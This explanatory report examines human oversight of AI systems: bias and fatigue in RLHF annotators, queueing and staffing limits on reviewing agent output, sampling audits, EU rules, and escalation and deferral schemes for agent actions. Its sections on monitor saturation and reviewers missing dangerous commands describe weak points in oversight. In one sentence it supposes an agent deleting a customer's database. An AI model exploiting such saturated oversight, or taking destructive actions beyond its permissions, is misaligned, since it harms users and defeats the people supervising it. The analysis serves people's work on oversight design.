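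Ferrara and colleagues' method estimates the bias during training and keeps it out of the language model. It removed 81% to 95% of the simulated bias and about half of the extra length. But a developer has to name the suspect feature beforehand, so the method can't catch a shortcut nobody has anticipated.

### Length, confidence and position

Tired annotators might favour answers that are longer, sound more confident or appear first. Researchers have measured all three tendencies in annotators generally, and the results vary widely.

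The evidence of a preference for longer answers is mixed. Unlike MultiPref, the data in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) show only a slight one, with chosen answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Even a slight preference can matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a small skew towards length.

A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that a spurious correlation doesn't explain length bias well, and that existing corrections often go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a case in which two such corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

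In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed more errors when the answer sounded confident. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of quality, though good answers may simply sound more assertive.

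The claim that annotators favour the first response has the least support. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators slightly favoured the second response, by 5.1%, possibly because stronger models had written more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and annotators chose the same response more than 90% of the time on average.

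Position bias is also the easiest bias to make harmless. A reward model scores each answer without any information about where it appeared on the screen. If software randomises the positions, an annotator's habit of clicking on the left becomes random error, which means more labels are needed but doesn't give the model a systematic preference. Randomising positions doesn't have this effect on biases related to length or confidence, which are properties of the answer itself.

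None of these results show that fatigue makes annotators rely more on shortcuts. Hosking and colleagues suggest that annotators look for ways to make the task easier, and that checking facts takes more effort than judging style. But in a related experiment in the same paper, annotators passed more than 97% of the attention checks, so people may use shortcuts even when they are paying attention. It is reasonable to assume that tired annotators use them more, since anyone can see which answer is longer without reading either.

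### What happens when developers drop inconsistent annotators

One response to poor labels is to exclude the people who produce them. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected data in *PluriHarms* that can be used to test this approach. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 chatbot requests, many chosen because they were borderline, from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed those ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

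Nobody had rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by topic. Three language models assigned the requests to 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. They calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means their ratings varied as much within a theme as in a random set.

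The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers simulated panels of five people and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from all annotators on 17 requests, while panels from the inconsistent half disagreed with them on 11.

The paper's headline result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Its detailed results suggest smaller effects. Removing those annotators flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and the headline figure appears to include another 11 flips from the opposite comparison. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would raise the overall average by only about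 6.6 points.

Changing one verdict in nine is still a large effect. It would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset with fewer borderline requests, where a modest shift is less likely to move a rating past the halfway mark.

It is also unclear whether the ratio identifies poor annotators. Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a request for help with stalking 90 could look less consistent than one who rates every privacy request 60.

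Other results in the paper are better evidence of unreliable judgement. A researcher judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent in meaning, but 16.7% of people's paired ratings for them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In a different dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

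### Does filtering remove real disagreement?

Li and colleagues built their dataset to study disagreement, which they regard as information about people's values. They found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate requests as more harmful, while more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Filtering out either group would change whose values the model learns.

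Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so their filter might not single out any demographic or psychological group. But it would still remove people with more permissive standards. A developer who wanted the model to reflect the public would end up with a sample of annotators who are stricter than the public.

It is also unclear whether filtering produces a better model, a question Ghafouri and colleagues leave open. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) studied simulated bodies that learned to stand, walk and run from preference labels. Training only on examples with high agreement between annotators didn't meaningfully improve the bodies' performance. Simulated movements are very different from chatbot answers, but the result is consistent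 with the mathematics of random errors, in which even a noisy label has some value.

A safer check would be to ask each annotator the same question twice. Someone who gives the same unpopular answer both times probably has an unusual opinion, and a developer can decide whether to include it. Someone who gives opposite answers has no stable opinion or didn't read carefully. This test preserves honest disagreement, but it can't detect a person who consistently chooses the longer answer.

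### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators' mood, attention and strain can push their preferences in a consistent direction. If a share f of labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state raises the preference for some kind of answer by δ, the average preference shifts by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would not reduce this shift.

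Shared working conditions could also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Survey researchers estimate this loss with a "design effect", 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. As an illustration, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1. These values give a design effect of 20.9, so 1,000 annotators would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

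Their hypothesis is more about distress than tiredness. They suggest that people who spend long periods reading about abuse or self-harm come to prefer answers that reassure immediately and put off practical advice. Annotators might bring that strain from content moderation, or develop it while comparing answers to distressing prompts. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of this from preference ranking. The same calculation would apply to tired annotators who favour long answers, but the size of that shift is also unknown.

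They propose an audit that looks for signs of the effect in finished models. Its 200 prompts are split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety requests, and each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures how often the answers validate the user's feelings, how early they do so, and how much reassurance they give compared with advice. The hypothesis predicts a strong effect on distressing prompts and little on neutral ones, while general training for a warm tone should affect both.

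Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the audit can't show what caused such a pattern. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3, an open language model, and is meant only to check whether the measurements work. It is particularly ill-suited to studying human strain because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for new comparisons used in Tülu 3's training.

### Records that would allow a direct test

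To find out whether fatigue or distress changes labels, researchers need records of the annotators' work as well as the models' answers. The most useful ones would be:

| Record | What researchers could test |
| --- | --- |
| A pseudonymous ID for each annotator | Whether the same person's choices change |
| Start and finish times for each judgement | Effects of speed, breaks and hours worked |
| The order of items and the position of each answer | Drift within a session and position bias |
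| Recent assignments, including distressing material | Whether strain carries over from earlier work |
| Dates of changes to instructions or models | Whether a new rule explains a sudden shift |
| Hidden repeats | Whether people become less consistent |
| Pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is wrong | Whether people rely more on shortcuts |

Hidden repeats are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who answers almost at random but far too few to measure a gradual decline.

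Detecting a decline would require pooling repeated judgments from many people. Suppose random errors rise from 10% early in a shift to 15% late in the shift. People would give the same answer 82% of the time when judging a pair twice while fresh, and 74.5% of the time when judging it twice while tired. A study would need about 470 repeated pairs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of items were repeats, that would take about 19,000 labels, which is feasible for a large AI developer.

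To test whether annotators share a shortcut, such as choosing long answers, researchers could shuffle the items so that every hour contains a similar mix, then check whether each person chooses long answers more often in the fourth hour than in the first. If so, they could assign breaks at random to see whether rest reverses the change.

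## How volume turns into staffing needs and delay

Reviewing everything a working system produces is daily work, unlike collecting 19,000 labels once for a study. The daily workload depends on the number of outputs and the time a person spends on each.

Suppose a chatbot produces a million answers a day and a person must approve each one before the user sees it. At 60 seconds an answer, close to the average for short chatbot conversations, one day's answers take about 16,700 hours to review. If each reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing and the rest on breaks, training and meetings, the company would need about 2,800 reviewers on duty. If each answer took seven minutes, like the long ones that CH-Wang and colleagues had people compare, it would need over 19,000.

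| Time per answer | Review hours a day | Reviewers on duty | Yearly wages at $20 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 833 | 139 | $8 million |
| 60 seconds | 16,667 | 2,778 | $162 million |
| 7 minutes | 116,667 | 19,444 | $1.1 billion |

The chatbot would need more reviewers than the table shows, because it runs every day. Someone who works 220 days a year covers 60% of those days, so keeping 2,800 reviewers on duty would take about 4,600 employees. Having a second person review every answer would double that number.

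The three-second row shows how few reviewers a company would need if none of them read the answers. Doctors in the Singapore hospital study dismissed most of their alerts in under three seconds. A company whose reviewers worked that fast would need only 139 of them on duty, and it could still truthfully say that a person had approved every answer.

Growth makes staffing harder still. GitHub, the site where most of the world's software is built, received about one billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it was receiving 275 million a week, about fourteen times the 2025 rate. Spending one minute on each commit would take about 109,000 reviewers working every day, though many commits don't need a separate review and programmers usually read several together. Whatever the starting volume, if the number of items grows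 fourteenfold and the number of reviewers grows by 20%, the time available for each item falls from 60 seconds to about five.

### Queues

Even a company with enough reviewers for an average hour can keep people waiting, because items arrive unevenly. The simplest formula for the delay covers one reviewer, with items that arrive at random and vary a lot in how long they take:

mean time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

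Here μ is the number of items the reviewer can handle in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive. The result includes both the wait and the review itself. For a reviewer who can handle 60 items an hour, it gives:

| Items arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
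| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 48 items an hour to 57 adds 19% to the work and quadruples the delay. The reviewer still spends only a minute on each item, so the extra time is spent waiting. At 60 items an hour, the reviewer falls further and further behind, even though an hour is exactly enough time to review 60 items. The reviewer can't work ahead during a quiet ten minutes, because the next items haven't arrived yet, and has no slack to make up the lost time later.

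Slack also determines how quickly a reviewer recovers from a rush. Suppose 90 items arrive in one hour, leaving 30 unreviewed. If arrivals then return to 48 an hour, the reviewer can work through 12 extra items an hour and clears the backlog in two and a half hours. At 57 an hour, the reviewer can work through only three extra items an hour, so clearing the backlog takes ten hours, assuming no second rush.

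Reviewers who share one queue clear items with much less delay than the same people working from separate queues. If ten reviewers each receive 57 items an hour in separate queues, the average delay is 20 minutes. If they all draw from a single queue of 570 items an hour, the delay falls to under three minutes, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. But teams can't always share work. A moderator who reads only Finnish can't help with a rush of Portuguese posts, and an engineer may be the only person who understands part of a program.

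Sharing work also can't help once more arrives than the whole team can do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Australian government, lists this among the ways systems of several AI agents can fail, describing it as oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

### Pressure to review faster

A manager with a growing queue can hire more reviewers, accept the delay, send fewer items for review or get reviewers to work faster. Hiring takes months, but reviewers can speed up the same day. If one reviewer receives 60 items an hour and spends an average of 60 seconds on each, the backlog keeps growing. Cutting the average to 50 seconds reduces the delay to five minutes, and 40 seconds reduces it to two.

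Spending a few seconds less on each item can therefore appear to solve the problem completely. The manager can see the shorter queue immediately, but the errors that reviewers now miss may not be found for weeks. Reviewers facing a deadline may also speed up without being told to.

Software teams have a version of this problem because AI agents now write much of the code that people used to write. In most companies, a second programmer reads a proposed change before the team adds it to the main program. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely dates the strain to January 2026, when new models began writing better code at most companies and engineering directors started saying that review was holding up their teams.

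Anthropic reports the same problem internally. By May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it added to its main programs. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review became "a new bottleneck".

Suppose an engineer used to spend eight hours writing a change and a colleague spent one hour reviewing it. Two engineers who took turns could finish eight changes in 72 hours of combined work, including eight hours of review. If agents then do all the writing and the pair finish eight times as many changes, review takes 64 of the 72 hours. To finish more than 72 changes in that time, they would have to shorten their reviews. Real changes vary in size, and Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but the example shows how review can grow from a small part of the job to most of it.

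The largest set of measurements comes from Faros AI, which compared two years of activity records from 22,000 developers. The median time a change spent in code review rose by 441.5%, according to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax (2026). Merges with no review rose by 31.3%, and task throughput per developer rose by 34%.

Most of the extra time in review is probably waiting. In the one-reviewer model, if a reviewer starts out 80% busy, 20% more work makes the average delay about five times as long. Software teams are more complicated than the model, but it shows that review time can rise this much without people reading five times as carefully.

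The rise in unreviewed merges is consistent with teams skipping reviews to keep up. But if the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed merges, rather than in their share of all merges, it may only reflect the larger amount of work. In the same data, production incidents per change rose by 243% and bugs per developer by 54%. Rushed review might be one cause, but so might worse code, larger changes or better recording of faults, and before-and-after records aren't enough to separate these causes.

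Many teams have responded by using software for some of the reviewing. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitHub's Copilot had carried out more than 60 million code reviews, ten times as many as less than a year earlier, and that an agent took part in more than one in five reviews on the site. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it can be merged into the main codebase.

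### How many agents one person can supervise

An agent that is waiting for approval usually can't make another request, so the queue for one person's agents can't grow forever. The delay appears as idle agents instead. Robotics researchers faced a similar problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots, and they estimate the maximum number, or "fan-out", with this formula:

agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention

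If a programming agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise (20 + 5) / 5 = 5 agents. While the person deals with one, the other four keep working, and each finishes its run just as the person becomes free to attend to it.

Real agents don't take turns so neatly. Two may stop at the same moment, and then one has to wait. The person also needs time to remember what each agent was doing, which the formula leaves out unless someone adds it to the attention time. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives these results for a person with five agents:

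| Conditions | Time each agent spends working | Average wait for attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly spaced requests | 80% | None |
| Requests at random times | 64% | 6 minutes |
| Random times, plus 2 minutes to switch between agents | 52% | 12 minutes |

If requests arrive at random and switching takes no time, the person is also idle for about 20% of the day because no agent needs help. A sixth agent would fill some of that time but make the others wait longer.

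Better agents can run for longer without help, but this lets one person supervise more of them only if checking time doesn't grow in proportion. If an agent runs for two hours and still needs only five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 25. Two hours of work usually leaves more to check, though, and if a proper check takes 30 minutes, the fan-out is back to five. An organisation that assigns 25 agents to each person is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that checking time won't grow with the amount of work.

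Anthropic's study of its own staff indicates how far AI agents' output already exceeds what people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They also calculated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in the legal and policy department, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

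Reading all of that output would take 424 hours, so an engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours could read about 9% of it. Even this is optimistic, because 250 words a minute is a normal speed for prose and nobody checks code that quickly. But much of what an agent writes along the way may not need to be read. Someone who wants to know whether a calculation is right can often check the result without reading every step, so the 424-hour figure doesn't show how much reading is enough.

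Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the same study found agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. That is far more idle time than in the worst row of the table above, and it could mean that employees run more agents than they can attend to. But if the measure includes gaps such as a session left open overnight, those hours would also count as waiting. An idle agent may also cost the company very little. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

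Supervision is also a growing part of employees' work with Claude. Wilmers and colleagues call it "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions and was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't measure how many hours a week people spend on supervision.

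The agents' requests don't reliably show how urgent they are either. One engineer compared the agents to children who are equally insistent whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. A person who answers requests in the order they arrive may leave a serious one waiting behind several trivial ones. Some employees have built an agent to sort the other agents' requests, a form of the selective review discussed in the next section.

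### Checking a sample

Reviewers can estimate how often a system fails by checking a random sample of its outputs. If a share p of all outputs are failures, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers check n outputs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

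Reviewers therefore need to check 30,000 outputs without finding a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are bad. At a minute each, that takes 500 hours, or one day's work for 83 people. Checking all of a day's million answers would take 2,778 people. The sample doesn't need to grow with the system, because 30,000 reviews without a failure support the same conclusion for a million outputs or a billion.

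If reviewers find one failure in the sample, they need about 47,000 checks to support the same claim, and if they find two, they need about 63,000. Even if the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, a sample of 30,000 will contain at least one failure about a quarter of the time.

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they catch only a share s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would need more than 220,000 clean reviews, or about 3,700 hours of work. People auditing a small sample may do much better than people trying to finish a coding task, and at a detection rate of 80%, 37,500 reviews would be enough. To use the formula, auditors have to measure their detection rate by planting known failures among the real outputs.

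The sample must also be random and come from the system that people are using. A month of clean reviews is weak evidence about a new version of the model, an attack that starts tomorrow, or requests too rare to appear much in the sample. Sampling can also miss failures that come in clusters. If one faulty update produces thousands of bad answers in an hour, a sample from the rest of the week could be clean.

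Sampling is good at finding a new fault that recurs at a steady rate. Suppose an update starts to cause harm in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and reviewers check 3% of the million answers given each day. The sample will contain three harmful answers a day on average. If reviewers recognise every harmful answer they check, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one on the first day. If they recognise only 13.6% of them, the chance falls to 34%, and the first discovery takes about two and a half days on average. By then, around 245 harmful answers will have appeared.

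Even perfect reviewers couldn't prevent most of the harm by sampling, because about 97 of the 100 harmful answers on the first day would be outside the sample. Sampling may be acceptable if the harmful answers are clumsy summaries that the developer can fix in the next version. It is a poor safeguard against an agent that deletes a customer's database, because the data is already deleted by the time an auditor learns that such failures are too common. A person or a program needs to check each irreversible action before it takes effect.

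### What online platforms report

Social media companies and online shops have faced this volume problem for years, and they combine automated decisions with human moderators. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to publish data on their moderation at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest platforms and search engines. Until recently, each company used its own categories and file formats. The first reports on a common template were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

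The reports separate actions that software took from those that involved human review. They also give the number of moderators, including those who work for contractors, and the languages they cover. A dashboard by Maynard combines the reports for the second half of 2025 from 33 services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Amazon.

Dividing a platform's human decisions by its number of moderators gives a rough estimate of their workload, but it can be badly wrong. The reports count actions such as removing a post, so a moderator who removes one in five of the posts they check has checked five times as many posts as the reports count. Moderators may also work part-time or cover posts from outside the EU. A company that handles obvious spam automatically leaves its moderators with the difficult cases, so a low number of decisions per person may mean slow, careful work.

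Platforms must also report how accurate their automated systems are, and rare failures again make this hard to measure. Precision is the share of the posts the software acted on that really broke the rules. Moderators can estimate it by checking a few hundred of those posts. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software caught, so estimating it also requires moderators to look for the posts it missed. If 1 in 1,000 of the remaining posts breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, and the true number of missed posts could be half or twice the estimate. A good estimate of recall therefore takes far more human review than a good estimate of precision.

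Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar public reporting for AI agents. One of its three measurements covers how well people and systems oversee the actions of agents inside the company, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon make some human review a legal duty. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess whether someone should get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

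Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the requirements the Commission proposed to postpone, and the final amendments are now in force. For uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, the duties start in August 2028, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

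Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. A company could meet it with sampling, automated alerts and a person who can step in, if that suits the risk. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas like policing and border control. If each person spends a minute on each match, 1,000 matches a day would take about 33 hours of review, or the work of six people.

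For other high-risk systems, the article sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A reviewer with three seconds per case could have the training, authority and working stop button that the law requires, but probably could not interpret the output correctly. Regulators may therefore have to look at workloads as well as job descriptions to decide whether oversight is effective.

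## Choosing which outputs a person sees

A company that can't read every output carefully can read some carefully and let the rest through unread. This may well be safer than glancing at every output for three seconds, but only if software can pick out the ones that need human review.

### Risk scores and thresholds

The simplest filter gives each output a risk score, say from 0 to 100, and sends the output to a person if the score reaches a threshold. Fixed rules or a second AI model can assign the score. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used both to screen the actions of programming agents. Rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest.

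Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. A missed danger is a dangerous output that scores too low, so nobody looks at it. A false alarm is a safe output that scores too high and takes up a reviewer's time. The table shows the trade-off with made-up figures for a day of 10,000 agent actions, 100 of them dangerous:

| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions escalated | Reviews needed | Dangerous share of reviews |
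| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5 | 1,980 | 2,075 | 5% |
| Medium | 20 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
| High | 50 | 99 | 149 | 34% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If a missed danger is 10 times as bad, the high threshold does the least total harm, equal to that of 599 false alarms. If it is 50 times as bad, the medium threshold does the least harm, and at 200 times, the low one does.

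These totals are correct only if reviewers catch every dangerous action they see. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, and suppose a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With perfect reviewers, escalation is worthwhile when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2%. If reviewers catch only a share s of the dangers, the expected benefit falls to 50sp. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, p would have to exceed about 13%. Poor reviewers should therefore see fewer actions, and the developer may do better to block the riskiest ones automatically.

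Filtering could also help reviewers miss fewer of the dangerous actions they see. Dangerous actions are 1% of all actions in the example but 14% of the medium-threshold queue, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. However, no human checks the actions that score below the threshold.

Breast screening is an example of the trade-off between reducing work and missing cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study that used AI scores to decide which mammograms radiologists could skip. With a low threshold, they could skip 17% of the work, but the skipped mammograms included 1% of the examinations with cancer.

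Turan found a much worse trade-off for agents. The study set a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that only needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, and the filter could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too. But Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, which favors sending everything to a person. In ordinary use, where nearly all actions are safe, the best threshold for escalation would probably be much higher.

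### Learning to defer

A risk score does not measure how well a reviewer would judge the output. An output that is hard for the software to judge may be just as hard for a person.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers came to take the reviewer into account. Early systems, which go back to work by Chow in 1970, passed a case to a person whenever the software's confidence was too low. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this didn't account for how well the person performs. They proposed learning to defer, in which a system learns from past decisions when a person is more likely than the software to be right.

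The two approaches can make opposite choices. Suppose a fraud detector is 70% likely to be right about one bank application and 90% likely to be right about another. A system that uses only the detector's confidence would send the first to an analyst. But if analysts are right 60% of the time on applications like the first and 98% of the time on applications like the second, the detector should decide the first and an analyst should decide the second.

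When there are several experts, the system estimates how likely each one is to be right and gives the case to the one with the highest chance, whether a person or the software. This is a practical problem when one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, because the system sends that analyst every case.

### Limits on each person's workload

Alves and colleagues designed a system called DeCCaF to prevent this. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about a case, and another estimates the same for each expert. A third component then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's cases, to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without giving any expert more cases than they can handle.

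Once capacity is limited, the system has to consider how much a person would add to each case. Suppose an analyst has time for only one of these two:

| Case | Software's chance of being right | Analyst's chance of being right | Gain from the analyst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| B | 85% | 99% | 14 points |

The analyst is more accurate on case B but more useful on case A, so case A should go to the analyst. Some mistakes are also worse than others, so when DeCCaF trains the models, it gives more weight to examples where a mistake would do more harm.

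Earlier methods for teams generally needed every expert's verdict on every training case, which few companies have, but DeCCaF needs only one expert's verdict per case. Alves and colleagues also train the software on all cases, including those it will probably hand over, because software trained only on the cases it was meant to keep would do badly on the rest when experts were absent.

Researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A filter flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the software shared the flagged cases about equally. In the main scenario, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. Across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%.

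The analysts' errors depended on the features of each application, which is more realistic than giving each person one fixed error rate. But they didn't depend on how many cases an analyst had already seen, so someone with a limit of 200 cases was as reliable on the last as on the first. DeCCaF can therefore keep assignments within a workload limit, but a manager can't use it to decide what that limit should be.

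### A deferral system that counts cases

Most research on learning to defer assumes that people's accuracy is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, FALCON, works through a session of 100 or 200 images and decides whether the AI or a person should classify each one.

The person is simulated, and their accuracy, w, depends on ρ, the number of images they have already handled. It first rises as they warm up:

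w = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ρ / ρ_peak)²

After ρ_peak images, it follows an S-shaped decline:

w = w_low + (w_peak − w_low) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here ρ_mid is the midpoint of the decline and k sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's examples, applied to a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after five images. It falls to 85% after about 38 images and then approaches 70%.

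FALCON bases each decision on the current image and the count ρ, which goes up by one when the person takes an image and stays the same when the AI does. Giving the person an image therefore has a downside, because it changes their accuracy on every later image. A system that considered each image separately would not account for this. FALCON uses reinforcement learning over whole sessions, with a reward of one point for each correct answer, so it can learn to save the person's best work for the images where it helps most.

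FALCON also sets a minimum and a maximum for the share of work given to people. To have the AI classify about 40% of the images, Zhang and colleagues set the person's share at between 55% and 65%. During training, one penalty grows whenever the person's share is above this range, and another grows whenever it is below. Without the minimum, FALCON could leave people out entirely when the AI was more accurate.

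Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. The scores below are roughly the average accuracy across all ways of dividing the work, from all human to all AI:

| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.0 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1 | 83.2 | 0.9 |
| Emotions in photographs (Flickr10K) | 64.4 | 63.3 | 1.1 |
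| Collagen fibres (MiceBone) | 86.1 | 84.6 | 1.5 |

FALCON's lead was larger when people's accuracy declined faster. On the everyday objects, when the systems had trained on the type of fatigue they would face, the lead was 0.8 points with people who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

These tests used real images but simulated people, and some of the simulated declines in accuracy are very steep. In the everyday-object tests, accuracy falls toward a minimum of between 40% and 50%. Hata and colleagues found no such decline in crowd workers over weeks of work, although their study couldn't rule out a decline within a shift. If real annotators' accuracy falls only slightly, the benefit would probably be closer to 0.8 points than to 5.

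The simulated person is also as likely to mislabel an easy image as a hard one. Real people and AI systems probably struggle with many of the same images, so giving people the AI's hardest cases would help less in practice than in the simulation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every image as equally tiring, and they plan to make harder images add more fatigue.

One test of FALCON used human data. In a 1997 mammography study, radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still beat the other methods when the simulated person followed that curve. But only the shape of the decline came from the radiologists, and the person's answers were still simulated. Another mammography study, mentioned earlier, found that readers didn't get worse at detecting cancer over time, so it isn't clear that this curve is typical even of radiologists.

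FALCON has no breaks within a session, and each new session starts with a fresh person. A company using it would have to decide when to reset the count. A ten-minute pause might restore most of someone's accuracy, and a system that kept counting through the pause would then hold back cases the person could handle well.

### When more escalation could let more danger through

Turan applied the idea of a tiring reviewer to approval requests from AI agents. If a reviewer has already handled a number of requests, called the load, the chance that they catch a dangerous one is:

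reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further request. Reliability is 50% at a load of 50 and 20% at a load of 65, where it stays. Turan ran the 125 agent actions through this formula at different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got past both the filter and the reviewer:

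| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, sending them every action lets 57% of the dangerous actions through. Having the filter escalate 64% of actions reduces that to 42%, or about 12 fewer of the 83 dangerous actions.

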